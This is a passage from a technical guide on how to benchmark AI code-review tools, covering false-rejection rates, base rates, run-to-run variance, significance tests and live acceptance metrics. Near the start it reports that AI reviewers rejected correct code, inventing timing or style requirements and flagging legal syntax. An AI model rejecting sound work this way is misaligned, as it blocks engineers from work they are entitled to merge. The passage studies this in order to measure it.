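| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

Across all 12, there were 325 false rejections and 59 missed bugs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 look about equally good at catching faults, but GPT-4.1 would reject more than half of an engineer's sound work. Models often misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements about timing or style, or flagged newer but legal syntax as wrong.

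A false-rejection rate also depends on the test. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct hardware modules, where it gave a verdict and a short reason, but 10.8% of the supposedly correct Python and Java programs in the replication's audited set, where it gave only a verdict. The two rates don't conflict, because the tasks and instructions were different and some of those programs later proved defective. But a buyer who saw only one rate could not estimate the other well.

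Mahmud's labels needed correction as well. Six modules had failed their tests because of how the simulator handles timing and start-up, not because of faults in the circuit's logic. These six accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs in the original set of 120 pairs. The bad labels made reviewers look too lenient, whereas those in the replication of Jin and Chen had mostly made them look too strict.

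Artificial faults can overstate recall while barely changing the false-alarm rate. Mahmud had 42 designs with both a real fault and an artificial one made by altering a single operation. On these, the models missed the real fault in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in 9 of 504. They wrongly rejected the correct modules, which both sets shared, 22% of the time in one set and 21% in the other.

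The weaker models did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. By default they gave the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Gemma 4 once declared a module correct, then explained that the module computed the wrong function. Asking three of the models to trace the circuit before deciding raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, mainly by reducing false rejections. Benchmark builders should therefore publish their instructions and answer format, since a different order can make the same model look much less prone to false alarms.

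Correct rejections need checking too, because a model that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs by accident. Mahmud had judge models compare each explanation with the actual fault, and a person reviewed the explanations they marked as false. Overall, 94% of the explanations identified the actual fault. Llama 3.3 70B, however, rejected 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. For its other rejections, the explanation was vague or mistaken, so an engineer would have known the module was faulty without learning what the fault was.

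### How rare bugs make false alarms more common

Matched tests contain as many faulty programs as correct ones, but a team's real submissions may contain far fewer. This share, called the base rate, strongly affects how often a rejection is right. If b is the share of submissions with bugs, m the share of bugs the reviewer misses, and r its false-rejection rate, then:

share of rejections that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + r(1 − b)]

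The corrected figures from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* for a verdict alone are r = 3.7% and m = 1.0%. If 10 in 100 submissions have bugs, the reviewer rejects an average of 9.9 of those 10 and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about 75% of its rejections are right. If only 2 in 100 have bugs, it rejects an average of 1.98 of those 2 and 3.6 of the 98 correct ones, so about 35% of its rejections are right.

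| Buggy submissions in 100 | Buggy ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.5 | 1.9 | 96% |
| 30 | 29.7 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 35% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. A team that saw only the 96% from a balanced test could adopt the reviewer and then find that most of its warnings were wrong.

When bugs are rare, nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering the false-rejection rate. With 2 buggy submissions in 100, even a reviewer that missed no bugs would be right in only about 36% of its rejections. Halving its false rejections would raise that to 52%. A reviewer with GPT-5.4's error rates on hardware code would be right in 27% of its rejections if 10 submissions in 100 were buggy, but in only 6% if 2 were.

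Asking for an explanation and a fix lowers the share of rejections that are correct from 75% to 65% at the higher of those two base rates, but it also gives the developer something to check. When the models rightly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. The tradeoff may be a good one if a person reads each rejection, but it is a poor one if an automatic system uses only the verdict.

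Label errors in the benchmark distort these estimates and would make a team underrate the reviewer. If 10 in 100 submissions are buggy, an estimated 75% of rejections are correct. That estimate would drop to 51% with the 10.6% false-rejection rate measured before the disputed programs were checked.

False-alarm rates on real pull requests are harder to predict, because the replication used short, single functions and a pull request may change several. If a reviewer had an independent 3.7% chance of wrongly objecting to each of five functions, it would raise at least one false alarm on 17% of clean changes. A team can estimate its own rate by running the tool on a sample of recent, apparently clean changes and having someone check each complaint. It can then combine that rate with its record of how often submissions contain bugs.

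## Running the comparison and reading the scores

Once the cases, answer key and scoring rules are ready, the builder runs the tools. The conditions of the run can change a score as much as the choice of tool does, and small differences between scores are often due to chance.

### The run procedure

1. **Record the exact configuration.** This includes the product's version, the model, its effort setting, the command and any custom instructions. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, for example, specify version 2.1.169 of Claude Code and its `/code-review` command. If an online product shows no version number, the builder should at least record the date.
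2. **Give every tool the same cases and the same access to the code,** as Greptile did with its separate copies of each project. All the runs should take place within a few days, which avoids the ten-month gap in Tenki's comparison.
3. **Choose between default and tuned settings.** Defaults show what a new customer would get. If the builder tunes one tool, the others need the same amount of tuning.
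4. **Set a limit on time and cost,** and report what each tool used.
5. **Decide in advance how to score failures.** Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave zero to any review that the harness could not read after one retry. This happened 11 times with Claude Haiku 4.5.
6. **Run every tool several times,** and report the average and the spread.
7. **Publish the raw reviews** and the score for each case, including failures.

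A useful check is to enter the same tool twice under different names. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this kind of null test, in which the true difference is known to be zero. If the benchmark results indicate that one entry is better, something is wrong with the procedure or the statistics.

A score can be meaningless without details of how the tool was run. *AACR-Bench* reports that Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1%. When Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.6, its precision was 7.2% and its recall 28.9%. Quoting either result as "Claude Code's score" would be misleading.

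### Testing a model or testing a product

The builder compares models by running each one in the same harness with the same instructions, and compares products by running each one as its customers would. These tests can produce different rankings because a product's instructions, search tools and filters also affect its reviews.

Li and colleagues ran five models in both Claude Code and OpenCodeReview, an open-source reviewer from Alibaba. OpenCodeReview uses fixed rules to choose which files to review, assigns a separate agent to each file, and deletes comments that the diff contradicts.

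| Model | F1 in OpenCodeReview | F1 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 21.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.9% | 10.9% |

Opus 4.8 came first in Claude Code and tied for last in OpenCodeReview. A buyer who chose a model from one product's scores could easily choose the wrong one for the other.

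With all five models, Claude Code found more of the known issues than OpenCodeReview did. With Opus 4.6, it found 435 of the 1,505 issues, compared with 301 for OpenCodeReview, but it made 5,980 comments to OpenCodeReview's 889. It also used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 13 minutes per pull request, compared with 83 seconds for OpenCodeReview.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Alibaba helped build both OpenCodeReview and the benchmark, and the benchmark's answer key includes findings from an internal review system and from Claude Code. If the internal system was an early version of OpenCodeReview, both products had an advantage over other tools, though not necessarily an equal one. The scoring rule also counts every unmatched comment as wrong, which lowers Claude Code's score more if many of its unmatched comments were valid.

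LangChain's experiment shows how much instructions can matter. Hollon reports that Luna, a small OpenAI model, did worse than expected in LangChain's basic harness because it tended to stop after reporting a few problems.

LangChain then gave Luna a new prompt with instructions to identify what the pull request changed, trace which parts of the system depended on the old behaviour, and check its findings against callers, tests and similar code. It ran Luna on 20 of the tasks, three times each. Luna could read and search the repository, as before, but could not run anything. Its score rose to 0.32, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored on the same tasks.

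Opus and Kimi were tested with the original harness and might have improved just as much with the new prompt, so this result doesn't show that Luna is the better model. The tuned run also used high reasoning effort, which may account for some of the gain. Hollon calls it a "harness comparison, not a pure model comparison".

### How much context to give

*SWE-PRBench* is the most direct test of whether more context improves a review. Kumar collected 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories and used the human review comments as the answer key. Each pull request had at least two substantial human comments, and Kumar removed those where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments.

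The benchmark has three fixed levels of context:

- **A:** the diff, a short summary of the main changes, and basic information such as the title (about 2,000 tokens)
- **B:** all of this, plus extracts from the changed files and related code (about 2,200 tokens)
- **C:** all of this, plus outlines of the tests (about 2,500 tokens)

Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests. A judge model, GPT-5.2, marked each comment as matching a human reviewer's comment, plausible but unmatched, or fabricated. The overall score gives credit mainly for recall and precision and subtracts points for fabricated and repetitive comments.

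| Model | Human-flagged issues found at level A | Score at A | Score at B | Score at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
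| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

According to the abstract, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues from the diff alone, but the lowest figure in the results is 21%. All eight models scored lower at C than at A. Kumar describes the decline as monotonic, although the two Mistral models scored slightly higher at C than at B.

The largest drop was on issues that require understanding other code in the same file, where the additional context should have helped most. Sonnet's score on these fell from 0.22 at A to 0.10 at B. Kumar attributes the drop to the models having trouble focusing on the changed lines when other code surrounded them.

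Another possible explanation is the small context limit. The diff gets at most 1,200 tokens and four files, while the average pull request changes nine files and about 280 lines, so even at level A the models often could not have seen the whole change. Level B is only 200 tokens longer than A, but the extracts from changed files alone are allotted 400 to 800 tokens, so the added context may have displaced part of the diff.

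Kumar recommends giving reviewers only the diff. The results are a good reason not to add a few automatically chosen extracts to a short prompt, but they are little evidence about agents that can open any file they need.

*AACR-Bench* also tested the effect of giving models three extracts found by keyword search, but its main results table seems to list those results under the wrong models. With the names corrected, keyword search changed no model's F1 by more than 0.7 percentage points. As printed, the table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 falling from 14.5% to 10.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's rising from 9.7% to 15.6%. A separate table divides recall by the amount of context each issue requires. Combining those figures gives Claude a recall of 43.6% with keyword search, which the main table lists under GPT-5.2. The other four models' results are misplaced in the same way.

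Some mistakes that seem to come from missing context may come from poor use of the context available. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms about functional problems and attributed 48 to a failure to understand the surrounding code. In one, the tool warned that unpacking a value might cause an error, although the same commit had explicitly created the value in a form that was safe to unpack.

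More context can still help when the tool is told what to look for. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, cited by Li and colleagues, found that combining a request for a full list of issues with added context substantially improved coverage. To measure the value of context, a builder should keep the model and instructions the same, make sure the whole diff always fits in the context window, and change only what other information the tool can access.

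### Repeating the run

The same tool can give different reviews of the same code. Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on SWR-Bench, which has about 950 known issues, and the model found only 27 of them every time. Most of the models they tested found more than 100 in a single run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs for agents that write code. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a vendor runs each version of its tool once and reports a gain of two or three points, the gain may therefore be due to chance.

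Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. One model still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between cases.

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

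More runs can't make up for too few cases. If a benchmark has n independent cases and the tool reviews each one K times, then:

variance of the average score = (variance between cases + variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the cases. Running each case twice instead of once lowers the total variance by a third, and running it four times lowers it by half, but no number of runs can lower it by more than two-thirds. Adding cases reduces both the variance from the choice of cases and the variance between runs.

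The judge model should also score each saved review more than once, to separate the judge's inconsistency from the tool's. In *VeeReview* (2026), a judge rated 19 pull requests three times under the same conditions and gave the same overall score every time for only 5 of them.

### Confidence intervals and paired tests

In Greptile's test, the company's own tool caught 41 of 50 bugs and Cursor's Bugbot caught 29. Even if everyone accepted the disputed answer key, 50 other bugs of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval estimates the range of true catch rates that fit each result:

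| Tool | Bugs caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| Bugbot | 29 of 50 | 58% | 44% to 71% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The slight overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean that the tools could be equally good. Reading it that way assumes, in effect, that Greptile had bad luck and Bugbot had good luck at the same time. It also ignores that both tools reviewed the same bugs, so an easier or harder set would probably have moved both scores in the same direction.

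A paired comparison uses only the bugs that exactly one tool caught, because bugs that both caught or both missed don't help to decide which tool is better. If the tools were equally good, each of those bugs would be equally likely to have been caught by either one. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

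Greptile caught 12 more bugs than Bugbot. It missed 9, so Bugbot caught at most 9 bugs that Greptile didn't. The table shows three possible splits.

| Only Greptile caught | Only Bugbot caught | 95% interval for Greptile's lead | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 to 36 points | 0.05% |
| 16 | 4 | 8 to 40 points | 1.2% |
| 21 | 9 | 3 to 45 points | 4.3% |

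Greptile's lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in every possible case, but its size is very uncertain. The result applies only to this answer key and these versions of the tools, and it doesn't correct for bias in the choice of bugs.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a low p-value, the probability in the last column, does not make a comparison reliable if each system was run only once. For example, an outage or a temporary change to an online model could affect every case in a run.

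Vendors often publish too little to allow a paired test. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) report CodeRabbit's finding that Astra caught 20% more bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult reviews involving several files. Astra caught 57.1% of the bugs, Sol 47.6% and a third model 42.9%, but the article does not give the total number of bugs. The smallest set that fits all three percentages has 21 bugs, of which Astra would have caught 12 and Sol 10. In a set that size, the 20% gain is two bugs. Even if Astra also caught everything Sol did, the models would differ on only those two bugs, and chance alone would give both to the same model half the time. Thorelli and Al-Hossami call their results early and directional.

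Comparing many tools can also produce false differences. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. The builder can choose the main comparisons in advance or use a method designed for several systems, such as those in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

### Several issues in one pull request

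The calculation for Greptile's test is simple because each pull request has one known bug. When a pull request has several, the results for those bugs aren't independent, because a tool may miss all of them if it misinterprets the change, or find several at once if it reads the right file.

If each pull request has m issues and the results within a pull request have a correlation of ρ, the usual margin of error is too small by a factor of about:

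√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Qodo's benchmark averages 5.8 issues per pull request. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between results for issues in the same pull request, the margin of error would be about 1.6 times as wide. For a tool with a recall of 60%, it would grow from 4 percentage points to about 6, as if the benchmark had about 240 independent issues instead of 580. Miller found that the margin was about three times as wide in a reading test that asked many questions about each passage.

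A simple remedy is to resample by pull request. The builder draws whole pull requests at random, with replacement, recalculates the scores, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much they vary. Results for the same pull request under different conditions should stay together in each draw. *SWE-PRBench* bases its intervals on 300 results per model, which come from 100 pull requests at three levels of context. If Kumar treated them as 300 independent cases, the intervals are too narrow. They already fail to separate the top four models, and wider ones would weaken the case for a gap between fourth and fifth place.

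The builder also has to choose how to average recall. In SWR-Bench, the PR-Review tool found 38% of the issues in pull requests with one known issue but only 9% in those with five or more. Pull requests with five or more issues made up 22 of the 500 faulty ones but contained about 18% of all the issues. Counting every issue equally gives a recall of 23%, which estimates the share of all known issues the tool finds. Averaging the recall of each pull request gives about 30%, which describes the tool's performance on a typical faulty pull request.

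### Giving precision or recall more weight

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which rarely matches a team's priorities. The more general formula is:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, the Fβ score is F1. A smaller β gives more weight to precision, and a larger one to recall. F0.5 therefore suits a tool whose false alarms would block merges, while F2 suits one that replaces human reviewers.

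Suppose tool A has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.30, and tool B has a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.60.

| Tool | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.55** | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.38 | **0.44** | **0.53** |

If the code has 100 known issues, and each correct finding matches a different one, tool A finds 30 of them and raises about 13 false alarms, while tool B finds 60 and raises about 111. Their F1 scores are almost the same, even though a team could reasonably prefer either one over the other.

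The choice of β doesn't always change the winner. With Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview beats Claude Code on F2 as well as F1, despite its lower recall. Claude Code would move ahead only if β were above about 2.7. The builder should choose β before seeing the results, because a vendor who chooses it afterwards can often find a value that puts its own tool first. Publishing precision and recall lets readers apply their own β.

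### Weighting issues by severity

A benchmark can also give serious issues more weight. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, count a critical finding as 4, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. (This is a different Kumar from the author of *SWE-PRBench*.)

Suppose the answer key has one critical issue and four minor ones, for a total weight of 6. A tool that finds only the critical issue has an ordinary recall of 20% but a weighted recall of 67%. One that finds only the four minor issues has an ordinary recall of 80% but a weighted recall of 33%.

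Kumar and colleagues tested five models on 100 small pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. Their main result is that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model that cost about three times as much per review. But Sonnet scored higher when the results were weighted by severity.

| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.486 | **0.558** |
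| Recall | **0.293** | 0.248 |
| F1 | **0.365** | 0.343 |
| Severity-weighted F1 | 0.485 | **0.543** |

Haiku reported more problems and found more of the known ones, but a larger share of Sonnet's findings were correct. Haiku's lead in ordinary F1 is small, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't establish small differences. They also ran both models on the 50 pull requests in Martian's fixed set, where Haiku's lead was larger, with an F1 of 36.4% to Sonnet's 27.1%. This supports the ordinary F1 result, but they report no severity-weighted score for that set.

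The averages also hide a large gap between planted bugs, where Haiku's F1 was 0.847, and real pull requests, where it was 0.066. Kumar and colleagues conclude that planted bugs greatly exaggerate what models can do. The real pull requests were much larger, which probably explains part of the gap, but their answer key was also weaker. It automatically treated the lines that each bug-fixing pull request removed or changed as the location of a bug. If the models reviewed the fixes rather than reversed versions like Greptile's, they would have lost marks for failing to report bugs that the fixes had just removed.

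The study's advice against combining models is also doubtful. It is based on a reported drop in recall, from 0.293 for Haiku alone to between 0.195 and 0.226 when a second model's findings were added. Keeping all of Haiku's findings and adding more can't reduce the number of known issues found, so those figures must contain an error or use a different calculation.

Severity weighting requires judgement, both in rating each issue and in choosing the weights. A bank might consider one critical flaw worse than 50 minor ones, while these weights treat it as equal to eight. The builder also needs a rule for false alarms, which have no severity in the answer key. If the benchmark uses the tool's own labels, a tool can reduce the penalty for doubtful findings by marking them as low severity. It is safer to have the judge assign those severities without seeing the tool's labels, and to publish the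 number of issues found and missed at each level.

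## Measuring tools on live pull requests

The benchmarks described so far score reviews of saved pull requests. Live measurement scores a tool by what developers do after it comments on their current work. It covers far more code than experts could label by hand, and the pull requests are too recent for a model to have memorised. But developers' reactions are an indirect sign of whether a comment was right, and an even weaker sign of what the tool missed.

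### How Martian's live benchmark works

The live half of Martian's Code Review Bench uses public pull requests on GitHub. Martian publishes the software in its repository there, withmartian/code-review-benchmark. The process has five steps:

1. **Find the pull requests.** The software searches GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, for recent pull requests where a known AI reviewer has commented.
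2. **Collect their history.** This includes the diff, the comments and the later commits.
3. **Extract the tool's suggestions.** A language model reads the diff and the tool's comments, then lists each suggestion that calls for action.
4. **Extract the developer's fixes.** The model reads the commits made after the review and lists the problems they fixed.
5. **Match the two lists.** The model decides which suggestions correspond to fixes.

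The scores are:

precision = suggestions that match a later fix / all suggestions

recall = later fixes that match a suggestion / all later fixes

Suppose a tool makes 6 suggestions, the developer then fixes 5 problems, and 3 of the fixes each match a different suggestion. Precision is 3/6, or 50%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%.

These fractions have the same names as the ones in a fixed test but measure something different. According to Qodo, the share of comments that developers act on is only a proxy for precision in Martian's methodology, and true recall would require a count of all the bugs, which the live data does not have.

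### The latest scores

Published counts of the pull requests differ. In March, *We Submitted CodeAnt AI to an Independent Benchmark* (Sood, 2026) gave a total of more than 200,000, while *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark* (Bansal, 2026) gave nearly 300,000 for CodeRabbit alone. Martian has described an analysis of more than 500,000.

Martian updates its ranking continuously. Butler (2026), in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*, lists the top five on 30 July 2026 but not the number of pull requests behind each score:

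| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 76.2% | 50.6% | 60.8% |
| ChatGPT Codex Connector | 73.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Cubic | 72.6% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Devin | 73.6% | 48.6% | 58.6% |
| CodeRabbit | 64.9% | 51.6% | 57.5% |

CodeRabbit came first in January and February with an F1 of 51.2%. It later fell to fifth place even though its score rose by 6 points. Its precision rose from 49.2% to 64.9%, and its recall fell slightly, from 53.5% to 51.6%. The product may have improved or become more selective, but the projects that use it may also have changed.

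### What counts as acceptance

Atlassian uses a simpler measure for the AI reviewer it built for its own developers and customers. Atlassian counts a comment as resolved if the developer who opened the pull request later changes the line the comment was attached to. This requires no judge model, but it doesn't check why the line changed. A comment warning about the missing tenant check in the invoice query would count as unresolved if the developer added the check in another file, and as resolved if the developer deleted the query for an unrelated reason.

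*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of the tool's use in more than 1,900 of Atlassian's repositories. The tool wrote over 54,000 comments, and developers resolved 38.7% of them, compared with 44.45% of comments from human colleagues.

The 61% of the tool's comments that led to no change on the line were not necessarily all false alarms, because more than half of the human comments led to no change either. Some of those human comments were probably questions or points that the author answered in conversation.

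Other studies define acceptance differently, and their rates vary widely:

| Study | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | The project adopted the AI's suggested code | 16.6% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The author changed the commented line | 38.7% |
| Martian, CodeRabbit in July 2026 | A later fix matched the suggestion | 64.9% |
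| *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) | Someone labelled the comment as resolved | 73.8% |

The tools, projects and dates also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much of the variation comes from the definition. But buyers can learn very little from an advertised acceptance rate if the vendor doesn't define it.

### How Atlassian filtered its comments

Atlassian used its resolution data to improve the tool. It trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to predict from a comment whether the developer would change the line. The tool posts only comments that score above a threshold, which Atlassian set using A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to different groups).

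The filter helped raise the resolution rate to between 40% and 45%, close to Atlassian's human rate, and Atlassian says coverage stayed about the same. But when the company extended the tool from a limited set of repositories to all of them, the rate dropped from about 40% to about 33%. Atlassian attributes the drop to the filter's narrow training data. The rate returned to about 40% after the company retrained the filter on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000.

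The resolution rate hardly changed when Atlassian replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that writes the comments. Atlassian considers this a sign that the filter is robust. It also suggests that the resolution rate is a poor measure of whether a new model detects more bugs, because whichever model writes the comments, the filter selects the ones developers are likely to act on.

A filter trained this way can remove valid comments that people rarely act on immediately. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, developers resolved 36% to 43% of comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They were less likely to resolve comments about design, which often require broader changes or more discussion. The filter also can't compare a comment with the code, because its only input is the comment's text, although Atlassian has a separate check for factual mistakes.

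As with precision, a filter can raise the resolution rate while deleting useful comments, so vendors should also report the number of accepted comments per pull request. Some vendors openly accept losing some useful comments. Eisenkot (2026), in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*, says that Baz is willing to miss marginal suggestions so that developers don't learn to ignore it.

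### Why acceptance is not the same as correctness

Developers can have good reasons to reject a correct comment. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* cites a study of 31,073 pairs of CodeRabbit comments and developers' responses, in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Some of the rejected comments were false alarms, while others repeated earlier feedback, fell outside the scope of the pull request or conflicted with the project's practices. A comment about an old bug in nearby code may be true and important, but the developer may leave the bug for later.

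*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) defines a helpful review more broadly, including one that raises a concern and leads developers to work on it together. Such a comment can be valuable even if nobody changes the code, but Martian's precision and Atlassian's resolution rate would both then count it as a failure.

Developers also act on bad advice. *Automated Code Review In Practice* reported faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections from the AI reviewer, despite the high resolution rate. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones. This is a reason not to treat every adopted suggestion as an improvement, though it does not prove that the suggestions were wrong, since a necessary check also adds code.

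Sometimes a developer fixes a problem the tool flagged, but for another reason, such as a failed test or a colleague's comment. Whether the tool deserves credit depends on what the benchmark measures. If it measures whether the tool's comments are valid, an independent fix is good evidence that the problem was real. If it measures how much the tool improves the code, the fix should not count, because the developer would have made it anyway.

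How a review is started may also affect a tool's score. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, analysed more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools in 178 repositories. Comments were more likely to lead to changes when they were concise, contained code or came from a manually started review. A developer who asks for a review is probably more willing to act on it than one who receives it automatically, so a tool that runs only on request may score higher without giving better advice.

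### Faults missing from recall

Suppose a pull request has 10 faults. The tool reports 3, the developer fixes those 3, and nobody notices the other 7. Live recall is 3/3, or 100%, even though the tool found only 30% of the faults.

Now suppose a careful colleague also reviews the code and finds 3 of the other 7, which the developer fixes. The tool's recall falls to 3/6, or 50%. Its review is the same in both cases, but it scores lower on the project with the better human reviewer.

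Bansal's claim that CodeRabbit "finds more real bugs than anyone else", based on its 53.5% recall, is therefore too strong. The figure means that CodeRabbit had suggested about half of the fixes that developers made after its reviews. It would fairly estimate the share of all bugs that CodeRabbit found only if those fixes were representative of all the bugs, including the ones nobody noticed. They probably aren't, because CodeRabbit's own comments prompted some of them.

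### Coding agents that accept every suggestion

The measure relies on someone considering each suggestion before acting on it, but a coding agent may apply them all. Martian found two patterns in its data, one with substantial human involvement and one that was mostly automated.

Suppose 60% of a tool's comments are valid, and human developers act on half of the valid ones and none of the others. Its measured precision is 30%. If coding agents then handle 30% of its comments and accept all of them, measured precision rises to 51% (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 100%), even though the tool's comments are no better.

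Agents could have contributed to CodeRabbit's rise in precision during 2026. If agents that accept every suggestion had started handling 31% of its comments, and developers had treated the rest as before, precision would have risen from 49.2% to 64.9%. But recall should also have risen to about 60%, assuming each accepted suggestion counted as one fix and the number of other fixes per comment stayed the same. Recall fell instead, so agents are probably not the whole explanation. The figures would fit better if CodeRabbit had become more selective in its comments.

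A live benchmark can reduce this problem by reporting the two patterns separately. Commits from a known agent account are easy to identify, but a person's account may also contain commits that an agent wrote.

### Two equally good tools with different users

The scores would not be directly comparable even if every pull request had a human author, because each tool has different users. Qodo reports that Martian itself calls direct comparisons between tools unreliable for this reason.

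Suppose tools A and B each make 1,000 comments, of which 80% are valid. Some teams act on 70% of valid comments and others on only 40%, perhaps because they are busier. Nobody acts on the invalid comments. Tool A is popular with the first kind of team and tool B with the second.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments to teams that act on 70% of valid ones | 900 | 100 |
| Comments to teams that act on 40% of valid ones | 100 | 900 |
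| Valid comments | 800 | 800 |
| Valid comments that developers act on | 536 | 344 |
| Live precision | 53.6% | 34.4% |

A leads by 19 percentage points, although the tools are equally good. Even if all of B's comments were valid, its live precision would be only 43%.

The difference also affects recall. Suppose the code each tool reviews contains 1,600 faults, so each tool finds half, and human reviewers prompt fixes for another 400. Live recall is 57% for A (536/936) and 46% for B (344/744). F1 is 55% for A and 39% for B, while the true F1 of both tools is 62%.

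Much smaller differences among users could change the real ranking. Greptile's precision in July was 2.9 percentage points higher than the Codex connector's. If 90% of both tools' comments were valid, the whole gap could come from Greptile's users acting on valid comments about 3 percentage points more often. Analysing more pull requests would not remove this bias.

Comparing the tools among similar teams can help. In the example, both tools have a precision of 56% among teams of the first kind and 32% among the others. Martian's dashboard can filter results by programming language, type of project, type of pull request, severity and size of the diff. These filters remove some differences between users, but not differences in how readily teams act on comments. Comparing tools within the same repository would be better, but only projects that use more than one tool can supply the data.

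### Random assignment

The most reliable remedy is to choose the tool at random for each pull request, separately within each repository. Both tools then review a similar mix of code for the same teams. If each tool's comments in the example were split evenly between the two kinds of team, both tools would have a precision of 44%.

Studies without random assignment can produce conflicting results. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that Atlassian's tool shortened the median time to complete a pull request by 30.8% and reduced human comments by 35.6%. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after a company adopted an AI reviewer. The tools may have had opposite effects, but the work or teams may also have differed. Atlassian describes its figure as a comparison between pull requests resolved by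 its tool and those resolved by people, and the ones that needed a person may have been harder.

One company, the Indian healthcare firm TATA 1mg, has come close to a randomised trial of its AI review tool. For about a month in 2024, it divided pull requests into three equal groups. The tool reviewed one group, and the other two served as controls (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025, *DeputyDev*).

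| Group | Pull requests | Average review time | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First control | 244 | 239.6 hours | 0.76 hours |
| Second control | 238 | 278.1 hours | 0.78 hours |
| AI reviewer | 239 | 198.0 hours | 0.41 hours |

The second control group shows how much the results can vary without any AI review. The averages for the two control groups differ by 39 hours, almost as much as the 42 hours between the AI group and the nearer control, so they are weak evidence of a benefit. The medians are more convincing, since the two controls almost match and the AI group's median is nearly half as long.

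Khare and colleagues do not explain how they assigned pull requests to the groups, so the assignment may not have been random. They also left out the largest quarter and smallest tenth of pull requests. The experiment compared one tool with no tool, and measured speed rather than the number of bugs found. Atlassian's A/B tests and GitHub's live experiments also tested only one product each, by comparing versions of it.

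### Checking for escaped bugs

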